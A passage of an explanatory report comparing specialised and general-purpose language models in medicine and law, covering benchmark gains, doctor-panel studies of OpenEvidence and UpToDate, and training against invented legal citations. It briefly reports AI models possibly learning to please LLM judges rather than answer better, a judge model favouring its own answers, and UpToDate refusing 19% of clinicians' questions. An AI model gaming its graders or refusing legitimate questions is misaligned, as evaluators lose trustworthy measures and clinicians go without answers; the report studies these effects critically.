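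Nine people with training in pharmacy, biology or related health subjects scored some of the same conclusions. For conclusions written from the title alone, they put MedGemma ahead by 0.43 points, slightly more than the LLM judges did. Ha and colleagues count this as not significant, but the nine people scored only 20 cases. With the same average gap and spread, about 47 cases would have been enough for significance. Only the LLM judges' scores show a statistically significant advantage for MedGemma, but the human scores support it and give no sign that the LLM judges were misled by a more professional style.

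The last row of the table is more worrying. For this test, the researchers reversed the findings in every summary, so that a treatment that worked appeared not to. Both models wrote fluent but false conclusions from these summaries, and MedGemma's medical training did not visibly help. The false conclusions scored roughly 0.84 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Conclusions from the correct summaries scored about the same, so a developer who relied on this measure could not have told true conclusions from false ones.

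### Gains that appear only when a judge marks the answers

Both Baichuan models did better against general-purpose models on free-text tasks than on tasks with checkable answers. Baichuan-M3 was level with its base model on the checkable tasks but led by 0.568 to 0.516 on free text. Baichuan-M2 was slightly behind the newer Qwen3 30B-A3B on the checkable tasks but led by 0.476 to 0.413 on free text. They may really be better at advising patients or explaining a diagnosis, which exams don't measure. Or they may have learned to write in a way that LLM judges like, since part of their training rewarded what another model approved of. Warner and colleagues tried to guard against this, and at least one of their marking prompts told the judge to ignore style, length and confidence. Still, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on the checkable tasks and eighth of 12 on free text, just behind Baichuan-M2,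 so the two rankings evidently measure different things.

The contrast is sharper for HuatuoGPT-3-27B. On HealthBench Professional, a version of the test built around doctors' own tasks, it scored 71.4, compared with 33.3 for its base model and 62.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But on MedXpertQA it scored 48.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.4, so the first result does not show that the small model knows more medicine.

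Chen and colleagues had trained the model on rubrics in the style of HealthBench's, which prepared it for that kind of marking. One of their examples asks for a letter referring a patient to a surgeon. The letter earns 10 points for explaining that the patient's kidney problems rule out a scan with contrast dye, and another 10 for starting with a prescribed sentence. The total therefore doesn't separate medical judgement from following instructions.

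HealthBench Professional deducts about 3 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, so longer answers don't explain the whole gain. One grader's preferences don't explain it either. When Chen and colleagues had three different models grade the answers of an earlier 8B version, its lead over Qwen3-8B was between 21 and 23 points each time. But all three used the same criteria, so the check can't show whether those criteria are the right ones. The absolute scores are less dependable than the lead. When Ren and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the same set of HealthBench answers, the scores were 0.247 and 0.420.

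In the German study by Doll and colleagues, the trained models' win rates rose along with their verbosity. A length deduction like HealthBench Professional's would have helped, because without one it is hard to tell how much of a judge's preference is for length.

The best-supported gains are on exam questions that the model answers from memory and a program marks, with a finished general-purpose model as the baseline. HuatuoGPT-3-27B's seven-point gain on MedXpertQA is one example. MedGemma's exam gains are probably real too, although longer reasoning may account for much of them. They may not carry over to patient care, since the 4B model did worse than its base model on hospital records. The large gains on HealthBench and the Baichuan models' lead on free text could reflect better medical advice, better presentation or both, because a judge's total score doesn't separate the two.

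## The dispute over OpenEvidence, UpToDate and general-purpose models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are specialist tools that answer doctors' clinical questions. Their makers don't disclose which models the tools use or how they trained them, and both tools probably rely heavily on retrieval from medical literature. Comparing them with general-purpose models can show whether a product built for medicine gives better answers, but not what fine-tuning contributed.

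The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that counted 271 million questions to OpenEvidence from more than 950,000 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions were outside the doctor's own field, where a doctor is least able to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct.

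### General-purpose models in first place

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues. The researchers, most of them at the NYU Langone hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All three general-purpose models could search the web, so the study didn't compare models with retrieval to models without it.

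On 500 exam questions from MedQA, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The general-purpose models also led on 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench.

The gap on MedQA is partly due to timing, because the researchers collected the tools' exam answers between September and November 2025 and the general-purpose models' answers in February 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), has the same scores for the tools but compares them with models from the same autumn. GPT-5 scored 96.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 94.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still scored significantly higher than both tools, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

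The third test, the most informative, used 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work. The researchers gave these questions to all five systems and to Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Three doctors from a panel of twelve rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. They gave 1 to 4 points each for clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. They could also add notes, and the researchers later sorted the notes on low-scoring answers by type of fault. The table shows the average ratings and the number of notes for four types of fault.

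| System | Average rating | Factual error | Incomplete | Missing safety information | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

All 12 doctors ranked the general-purpose models above the two tools on average, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.10 and 0.20, although most scores for the same answer were within a point of each other.

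### Clearer answers or more correct ones

The six systems differed most on clarity and least on clinical correctness. OpenEvidence had the lowest clarity rating, 2.84. If its overall rating is the plain average of the four scores, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, closer to the general-purpose models but still behind them. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication, not knowledge.

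The doctors' notes only partly support this. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 notes about disorganised answers, but also for 12 of the 33 about missing safety information, which is a fault in content. These counts are rough because the notes were optional and the researchers chose the categories after reading them.

The rates at which the doctors flagged hallucinations (p = 0.42) and harmful content (p = 0.55) did not differ significantly between systems. With only 100 answers per system, the study could easily have missed a real difference in such rare errors. But the result does not support the idea that a medical product protects doctors from hallucinations better than a general-purpose model with web search.

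One of the journal's reviewers suggested giving all the answers the same length or format. According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers declined because layout and length are part of what a doctor gets from each product. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product, but it means a well-organised answer could earn a higher rating than a poorly organised one with the same medical content. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, said in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that general-purpose models would have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational.

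So it may have been the general-purpose models that benefited from presentation. But being clear is different from sounding expert. The top mark on the rating scale was for answers that were "exceptionally clear and skimmable", and an answer dense with trial names and drug classes can sound expert but be hard to skim.

### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence called for the journal to retract the paper and for a public apology. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told STAT News that comparisons like the paper's mislead physicians (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). The company's first objection was that the general-purpose models had seen the test questions in training. Vishwanath and colleagues accept that the models may have seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions, but reply that the 100 hospital questions had never been public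 and that the general-purpose models led on those too.

This is a good reply, and OpenEvidence has used exam scores itself. Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering* that the company announced in 2025 that its AI had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam. In July 2026, Nadler told Palmer that the company would not give researchers programmatic access for multiple-choice tests. In September, the company announced that its new model, Darwin, had achieved a perfect score on MedQA, Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

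OpenEvidence also argued that HealthBench rewards style. In one example it gave, its answer scored 20% worse because it lacked a specific email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance". A reviewer had made a similar point about the first version of the study, in which a single OpenAI model graded OpenAI's GPT-5 on OpenAI's test. The researchers switched to a majority vote of three judges, but used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same models the study was testing. They now describe the doctors' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

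Another objection is that the researchers typed each question into the tools' websites by hand but sent questions to the general-purpose models through an API, an interface for software. A website can add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers reply that the tools offered no API, and that using websites for every system would have added more uncontrolled differences without revealing the tools' settings.

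There is some evidence that collecting answers by hand lowers scores. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested several clinical products both by hand and through an API, on about a tenth of its benchmark. The answers collected by hand scored lower every time, but the API tests came up to two months later, so the products may have improved in between. Copying text from a website can also spoil its layout. If that happened here, the doctors marked OpenEvidence down for a fault its users never see, and the clarity rating would have suffered most.

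OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for API access to build a competing product at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required. The earlier version of the paper discloses that Oermann consults for Google, whose Gemini was one of the models tested. None of this shows that the doctors, who didn't know which system they were rating, favoured any system. A conflict of interest would matter more for the choice of questions, and OpenEvidence complained that the researchers hadn't explained how they chose them.

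UpToDate's makers objected to how the study treated caution. UpToDate refused 19% of the hospital questions, while OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models refused between 1% and 3%. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* quotes the company as saying that the study "confused clinical quality and complete-sounding answers". The company argues that refusing a vague or risky question may be safer than answering it. That is true of some questions, but working clinicians had needed answers to these, and the other systems answered nearly all of them without producing significantly more harmful content.

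### OpenEvidence in first place

Three days after the paper appeared, according to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The researchers posted their results before the end of the month. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The main test used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in a single week. For each question, doctors in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled, identically formatted answers side by side. They chose the better one, or called it a tie, for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

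The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

When the doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, for example, they found OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time, and called the rest ties, which gives OpenEvidence a win difference of about 30 percentage points. Averaged over all three opponents, OpenEvidence's win difference was 24.7 points for accuracy and between 26 and 39 points for the other four qualities. No other system had a positive win difference on all five qualities.

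OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the doctors who took part. It wrote to 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which, so the company had little opportunity to influence the scoring. It had more influence over which questions and doctors were in the study.

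Feng and colleagues checked for some of the biases this could cause. About half the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts, and they may have recognised its style or been used to it. Doctors with accounts gave OpenEvidence a larger lead for accuracy than those without (33.8 points against 22.6), but both groups put it first. It also came first on a separate set of 187 HealthBench questions, although its lead for accuracy there was only 14.1 points.

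The researchers also examined the length of the answers. The table shows each system's win difference for accuracy. Only the last two columns include results from doctors who saw the answers' citations.

| System | All comparisons | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +6.1 | −25.5 |
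| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

OpenEvidence led even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its first place. But length may well explain much of GPT-5.5's last place, since its answer was shorter in 83.4% of comparisons. All three general-purpose models won more often than they lost when their answers were longer, and the reverse was true when their answers were shorter. Longer answers may win because they contain more correct detail, or because doctors take detail as a sign of accuracy. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, although researchers can adjust ratings for length and formatting.

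The ratings for source quality are even harder to interpret. Two thirds of the doctors saw the answers without citations, yet they still judged OpenEvidence's sources to be more authoritative, by 38.8 points. They may have relied on guidelines and trials named in the text, which is legitimate evidence, but they were rating how well-sourced an answer seemed. Among doctors who saw the citations, the lead was 59.3 points. OpenEvidence's references appear to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 of them and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the references support the claims in the answers.

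The accuracy ratings also depended on the doctors' own knowledge and impressions. The doctors took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and make five judgements, which left little time to look anything up.

### How two blinded panels could disagree

Both studies used doctors who didn't know which system they were rating, but they differed in almost every other respect.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
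|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU Langone's internal GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Doctors | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| Rating | 1 to 4 for each answer | Choice between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | API |
| Formatting | Left as it was | Identical |
| Qualities rated | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |

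The most obvious explanation is that the studies used different questions. Each study took its questions from a platform built on one of the competitors, and doctors may learn what each platform is good at and choose their questions to suit it. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU doctors' questions were short and that those in the later study were far longer. Yet the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print are each at most a sentence long, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. Length may therefore matter less than Oermann suggests.

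The questions can't be the whole explanation, because the results also conflict on HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed the general-purpose models there when LLM judges marked its answers against OpenAI's criteria, but led when doctors compared the answers freely. The doctors may have preferred OpenEvidence for medical strengths that aren't covered by the criteria, or for an authoritative style, which isn't covered either.

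Using language models instead of doctors as graders doesn't seem to explain the conflict either. Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude make the same comparisons as the doctors. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but ranked the others quite differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), which draws on 9,217 scores from 160 clinicians, likewise reports that leading models often disagree with doctors and with each other when grading medical answers. So the fixed criteria may have mattered more than whether doctors or models applied them.

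Newer model versions explain at most part of the change. The second study used newer versions of GPT and Claude, but both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence comfortably in the first and lost to it in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, or the studies' different methods may have caused the reversal.

The choice of which qualities to assess probably mattered a lot. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity in the first study, but the second study didn't assess clarity or keep the original formatting. It did best on source quality in the second study, which the first study didn't assess. A product that gives well-referenced but poorly organised answers could therefore do badly in the first study and well in the second with the same medical content. The studies are easiest to compare on correctness, where they conflict less than the headlines suggest,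 because the first found little difference between the systems and the second found many ties.

### Scoring the recommendations themselves

Wu and colleagues used a method whose results should depend less on presentation. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice and made 1,000 variants of them. For each case, specialists rated possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. A system loses marks if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out an important one. An assured tone doesn't raise the score, although a longer answer can include more of the right actions.

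The July 2026 version tests OpenEvidence and three other retrieval-based clinical tools through APIs. It doesn't include UpToDate. According to Palmer, the tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. Most of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Default answer length may explain part of that gap. When the researchers' prompts encouraged complete recommendations, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The clinical tools as a group still outperformed the four best general-purpose models under every prompt. This is the best evidence in the dispute that specialist tools can give better advice, not just advice that doctors prefer. It remains unknown whether the advantage comes from retrieval, prompts or training.

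The rankings go out of date quickly. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad called the *Nature Medicine* paper obsolete on publication because its newest answers were already four months old. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that by July, Wu and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Newer general-purpose models have come out since, and OpenEvidence released three new models in September.

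## Legal models trained to stop inventing law

OpenEvidence's references appear to be real, but language models that answer legal questions from memory often cite laws that don't exist or attach the right rule to the wrong section number.

An invented citation is the clearest example of a model sounding expert while being wrong. "Under BGB § 857, possession passes to the heir" correctly cites the German civil code. If a model writes § 587 instead, the sentence sounds just as professional, but the citation is wrong. Anyone with the statute book can check the citation, which makes it easier to judge than a medical answer, whose quality doctors can disagree about.

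As in the experiments on tone and facts, the form of a citation is easier to learn than its content. A citation normally tells readers where to check a claim, so an invented one gives them reason to trust the answer until they look it up.

### Five kinds of legal error

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, trained two models specifically to stop inventing law. To measure the problem, they built LegalHalBench, a set of 1,988 questions about Chinese law. Most are civil questions that people had put to a law firm, on subjects such as inheritance and lending, and the rest come from criminal judgments. The researchers distinguish five errors:

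- **Wrong name:** calling the Clean Air Act the "Air Protection Act".
- **Wrong number:** citing section 302 when the rule is in section 303.
- **Invented provision:** citing an article on data privacy in a law that has no such article.
- **Irrelevant provision:** citing a real rule about road safety in answer to a question about inheritance.
- **Unlawful advice:** recommending something the law forbids.

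The evaluation used three measures. The first, which we can call the exact citation rate, is the share of quoted provisions whose name, number and wording all match a real provision. Software checks this by comparing each quoted provision with the most similar one in a database of statutes. For the second, a language model scores the relevance of the quoted law from 0 to 10. A provision with the wrong number can still score well if its content is right. For the third, GPT-4-turbo compares the advice with the correct statute and scores the advice's truthfulness, also out of 10.

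Three lawyers checked samples of 100 answers and agreed with the software about exact citations 98% of the time. Their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.82 for relevance but only 0.62 for truthfulness, so the truthfulness scores are the least dependable.

### Copying good answers, then correcting bad ones

To build their training data, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo answer 12,149 existing legal questions. GPT-4-turbo also invents provisions, so they found the closest real provision to each one it cited and had it revise the answer. They produced another 3,883 examples by starting from real provisions and asking for a question about each.

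The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning on these answers. The second was a form of preference training, which they repeated three times:

1. The model answers the training questions itself.
2. Software drops the questions on which it quoted no false law and came close to the reference answer.
3. For the remaining questions, the training favours the reference answer over the model's own.
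4. The updated model starts the next round, in which the remaining questions are harder.

Ordinary preference training has a weakness here, because it rewards only the gap between the two answers:

preference loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the better answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse answer)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap counts. Suppose an update halves the probability of the better answer and cuts that of the worse answer to a tenth of what it was. The part in square brackets is then log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6, and the loss falls even though the model has become less likely to recite the right provision. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second term, which directly raises the probability of the better answer whenever the model's own answer contained false law. Without this term,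 their best model's exact citation rate was 32.9% instead of 38.4%.

### More exact quotations and slightly better advice

| Model | Exact citations | Relevance | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B, base model | 6.5% | 5.12 | 8.52 |
| GLM4 9B, first stage | 26.9% | 5.83 | 8.77 |
| GLM4 9B, both stages | 38.4% | 7.03 | 9.08 |
| Qwen2 7B, base model | 7.5% | 5.63 | 8.57 |
| Qwen2 7B, first stage | 24.2% | 5.18 | 8.59 |
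| Qwen2 7B, both stages | 27.4% | 5.93 | 9.18 |
| LexiLaw, an earlier legal model | 17.6% | 6.49 | 8.49 |
| wisdomInterrogatory, an earlier legal model | 18.1% | 5.44 | 8.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8% | 6.42 | 8.88 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 6.95 | 9.30 |

Both trained models beat their base models on all three measures. GLM4 also improved from 54.4% to 63.0% on multiple-choice case analysis from LawBench, a separate test, which is good evidence that the training made it more accurate.

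Even the best model got more than 60% of its quoted provisions wrong in some way, but this measure counts even an accurate paraphrase as an error. GPT-4o mini almost never quoted a provision exactly, yet its advice scored higher for truthfulness than advice from either earlier legal model.

In the first stage, by contrast, Qwen2's exact citation rate more than tripled, while its relevance score fell and its truthfulness hardly changed. Copying good answers taught it to cite the law more accurately but did not improve its advice. Its advice improved only in the second stage, which trained it to avoid its own mistakes.

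Looking up the provision is an obvious alternative to memorising it. Hu and colleagues gave several models the three most relevant provisions from a search, which made their answers only slightly more similar to the reference answers, if at all. They did not report exact citation rates for this test, although having the text in the prompt should help most with exact quotation. It is therefore unclear whether their training prevents invented law better than retrieval does.

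### A judge that ignored whether the law was real

Hu and colleagues measured helpfulness separately by having GPT-4-turbo choose between paired answers. It gave each answer up to four points for helpfulness, two for the relevance of the law it cited and two for completeness. They told it to ignore whether the cited law was real.

If two answers are equally helpful and complete, one that invents a provision fitting the question perfectly scores higher than one that cites no law, because it gets two points for relevance instead of one.

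The final GLM4 model beat the earlier legal models and the open general-purpose ones on this test. Training improved both accuracy and preference, but the two measures didn't always agree. GLM4 won or tied more than 75% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o's advice scored higher for truthfulness.

The preference result also can't confirm the accuracy result, because the judge was told to ignore false citations. The judge, GPT-4-turbo, had also written the training answers, so it may have rated answers in a similar style more highly. Publishing the two measures separately was sensible, because a developer who published only the win rate could have presented a model that invents suitable laws as an improvement.

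### Easy and hard questions about German law

In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) kept the training method the same and varied the training questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions and answers that language models wrote from German statutes.

For the simple set, GPT-4 read a passage and wrote a few questions about it. A typical one asks which provision governs the inheritance of possession, and the answer is BGB § 857. The graded set has four levels of difficulty:

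- **Level 1** asks what a provision means.
- **Level 2** asks what a client might ask, without naming the law. For example, an heir wants to know whether to wait for the court before collecting a dead brother's belongings.
- **Level 3** describes a situation. An acquaintance removes valuables from a dead tenant's flat before the heir arrives, and claims that the heir doesn't possess them yet.
- **Level 4** requires several provisions at once.

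A language model then checked the graded set against the statutes and discarded about a quarter of it, leaving 23,905 pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests. GPT-4.1 judged the open answers.

| Model and training data | Open, web documents | Open, civil code | Multiple choice, web documents | Multiple choice, civil code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 43.0 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
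| Llama 3.1, simple | 35.4 | 37.6 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1, graded | 55.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3, none | 38.7 | 36.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 3, simple | 41.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 3, graded | 54.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 75.1 |

The simple data made Llama 3.1 worse at open questions and hardly changed either model's multiple-choice scores. The graded data improved both models on every test. The prompts for both sets asked for answers in a lawyer's tone, so tone alone doesn't explain why only the graded data helped consistently. Training on the simple set could well make Llama sound more like a lawyer and be wrong more often, although Bashir and colleagues didn't measure the tone of the models' answers.

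It is less clear what the models learned from the graded data. The training data excluded the sections of the civil code used for testing, so the models can't have learned those sections from it. They may have become better at applying law they already knew, or at writing the kind of answer the judge expected. Gemma 3 gained 39.6 points on open questions about the civil code but only 8.1 on multiple-choice ones, which suggests that the form of the answers mattered a good deal. The multiple-choice gains of 4 to 8 points are a safer estimate of the improvement in accuracy.

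The researchers filtered only the graded set, so the filtering may explain some of the gains. The gains also didn't make the models generally competitive with larger ones. Gemma 3 slightly outscored GPT-5 on open questions about the civil code, 76.4% to 74.7%, with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, but GPT-5 led by 23 points on open questions about web documents.

### How much of a bar exam gain is format

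An experiment with the US bar exam allows an estimate of how much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from the form of the answers. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on up to 1,514 practice questions in seven subjects, then tested them on 200 other questions with four options each. The models had to give the area of law, an explanation and the letter of the option they chose, all in a set format. An answer counted as wrong if the researchers' software couldn't find a letter in it.

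They repeated the test with many different prompts and formats. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

| Training questions per subject | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy | Unreadable answers (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 45% | 30.5% |
| 1 | 46.1% | 48% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 52% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 52.5% | 54% | 1.6% |
| Up to 225 | 51.6% | 52% | 0.7% |

With 20 questions per subject, mean accuracy rose by almost 17 percentage points, which looks like a lot of law to learn from 140 questions. But the untrained model gave a readable answer only 69.5% of the time. Its accuracy on readable answers was therefore about

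35.8 ÷ 69.5 = 51.5%

After training, the same calculation gives 52.5 ÷ 98.4, or 53.4%. So nearly all of the improvement came from answering in a readable form. This is a rough estimate, because the untrained model may have given readable answers mainly to easier questions or with better prompts. But it is consistent with the results for the best prompt and format, where accuracy rose only from 56.9% to 59.0%, a difference of about four questions.

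Many of the unreadable answers came from the untrained models repeating a sentence until they ran out of space, and one training question per subject was enough to stop this. Llama 2 may also have learned a little more law, since its accuracy on readable answers rose from about 32% to 39% with the full training set.

Fernandes and colleagues also tested whether professional structure helps. The explanations in their practice questions were informal, so they had a larger Llama model rewrite them in the order law students learn for exams: issue, rule, application and conclusion. Llama 3 reached similar accuracy with both versions, though it improved more steadily with the structured one. Llama 2 showed no clear benefit. A trained Llama 3 could follow this structure and still choose the wrong answer almost half the time. The researchers didn't check whether the trained models' own explanations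 were correct.

### A Korean model that came closer to lawyers' wording

In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) meant their model partly to sound like a lawyer, because it has to draft legal complaints and petitions. They trained a Korean model with 11.5 billion weights on about 770 million tokens of legal text and twice as much general text, then applied supervised fine-tuning. They measured how closely the wording of its answers matched reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, and had GPT-4o score the quality of its answers out of 10.

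LegalMidm's word overlap was 37.3, compared with 23.4 for the general-purpose version of the same model, and its quality score was 7.65, compared with 6.99. LegalMidm had evidently learned the wording of Korean legal summaries, since its overlap on summaries of court judgments was 47.9, compared with 30.8 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. But GPT-4o gave the two models' summaries almost the same quality score, 8.62 for LegalMidm and 8.64 for Qwen.

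The researchers also compared training without the text of the law, training with it added to the questions, and training the model to write it out after each answer. The model trained to write it out scored 56% on a multiple-choice test, compared with 64% when the text was left out and 65% when it was added to the questions. Its answers to open questions had more word overlap with the reference answers than those of the model trained without the text (16.8 compared with 14.6), but a slightly lower quality score (5.70 compared with 5.99).

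With only 100 test questions per task, the eight-point drop could be due to chance. It also conflicts with the results for GLM4, which improved at multiple choice after being trained to recite provisions. The results may differ because GLM4 was also trained to avoid the provisions it had made up, whereas LegalMidm was trained only to copy. Training a model on references it hasn't already learned may make it more likely to guess.

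### The case-law model that OpenAI built with Harvey

Statutes form a finite list that a model could in principle memorize, but case law is much larger and grows constantly. In 2024, OpenAI and the legal start-up Harvey announced a custom model for American case law. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the companies had first tried ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval. They then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, starting with Delaware case law and expanding to the whole country. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* adds that the team modified every step of training and used feedback from lawyers.

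The companies reported that the custom model gave 83% more factual responses and that lawyers from ten of the largest law firms preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, also said that the model didn't make up cases and that the case cited for each sentence supported it.

OpenAI did not give the number of questions, GPT-4's score or the grading method on either page. Without GPT-4's score, the 83% increase is hard to interpret. If GPT-4's responses were factual 30% of the time, the custom model's were factual about 55% of the time, and nearly half were still wrong. If GPT-4 scored 54%, the custom model scored about 99%.

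The preference figure is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Weinberg explained that the lawyers usually preferred the custom model because its answers were longer and more complete. The answers also covered more relevant cases, which is a real advantage, but the figure doesn't show how much of the preference was due to that rather than to length.

The results don't isolate the effect of training either. In an interview for LawNext's *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024), Harvey's founders described a system that combined the trained model with case-law search and software for detecting hallucinated cases. If the lawyers saw answers from this full system, the search may account for much of the improvement.

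The model's fate is unclear. When Harvey (2025) added models from Anthropic and Google to its product in May 2025, it didn't mention the case-law model. By then, seven newer models running in Harvey's software outscored its earlier system on the company's own benchmark. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models' scores on that benchmark rose from 60% in 2024 to 90% with the GPT-5 generation. Case law remained difficult, however. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes case-law research problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search, though Harvey picked the problems because the models failed them.

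In the 2025 announcement, Harvey also said that experts' preferences increasingly depended on tone, style and structure, because the models were converging on the right answers. If so, a preference test like the one from 2024 would now be an even weaker measure of accuracy.

Harvey has since gone back to training and announced Tenet, a version of the open model Kimi K3 trained with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated assignments. In each assignment, the model searches a client's files and writes a document, which a language model marks against about 50 criteria. On new assignments, the share of documents that met every criterion rose by 9 percentage points, to nearly double the base model's share. On contract work it rose by 2 points, or one assignment out of 50.

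Tenet had become better at legal work, particularly at including details and citations, but its scores on tests of legal knowledge hardly changed. On one set of hard questions, its score went from 36.0% to 36.8%, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

Some of Tenet's lead may also come from Harvey's software. On a corporate law test by the company Mercor, Kimi K3's published score was 58.8%, but it scored 67.5% in Harvey's software without further training. Harvey ran Tenet in that software and mainly compared it with the published 58.8%, although 67.5% would have been the fairer baseline.

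Harvey fine-tuned another open model, GLM-5.2, to extract information from large sets of documents. The model learned to leave a question unanswered when it didn't apply to a document. It scored 3.6 points higher than the strongest competing models on answer quality and 12.1 points higher on citation quality. The citations point to documents the model is given, so it doesn't need to remember them, and a lawyer can check each one by opening the file.

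## Financial models from BloombergGPT to Fin-R1

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known specialist model in finance, which Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing model. The model has 50 billion weights. About half of its training text was general and half was financial. Most of the financial text came from websites that Bloomberg had picked for their subject. Company filings made up only 2% of all the training text, and Bloomberg's own news and analysis less than 1%.

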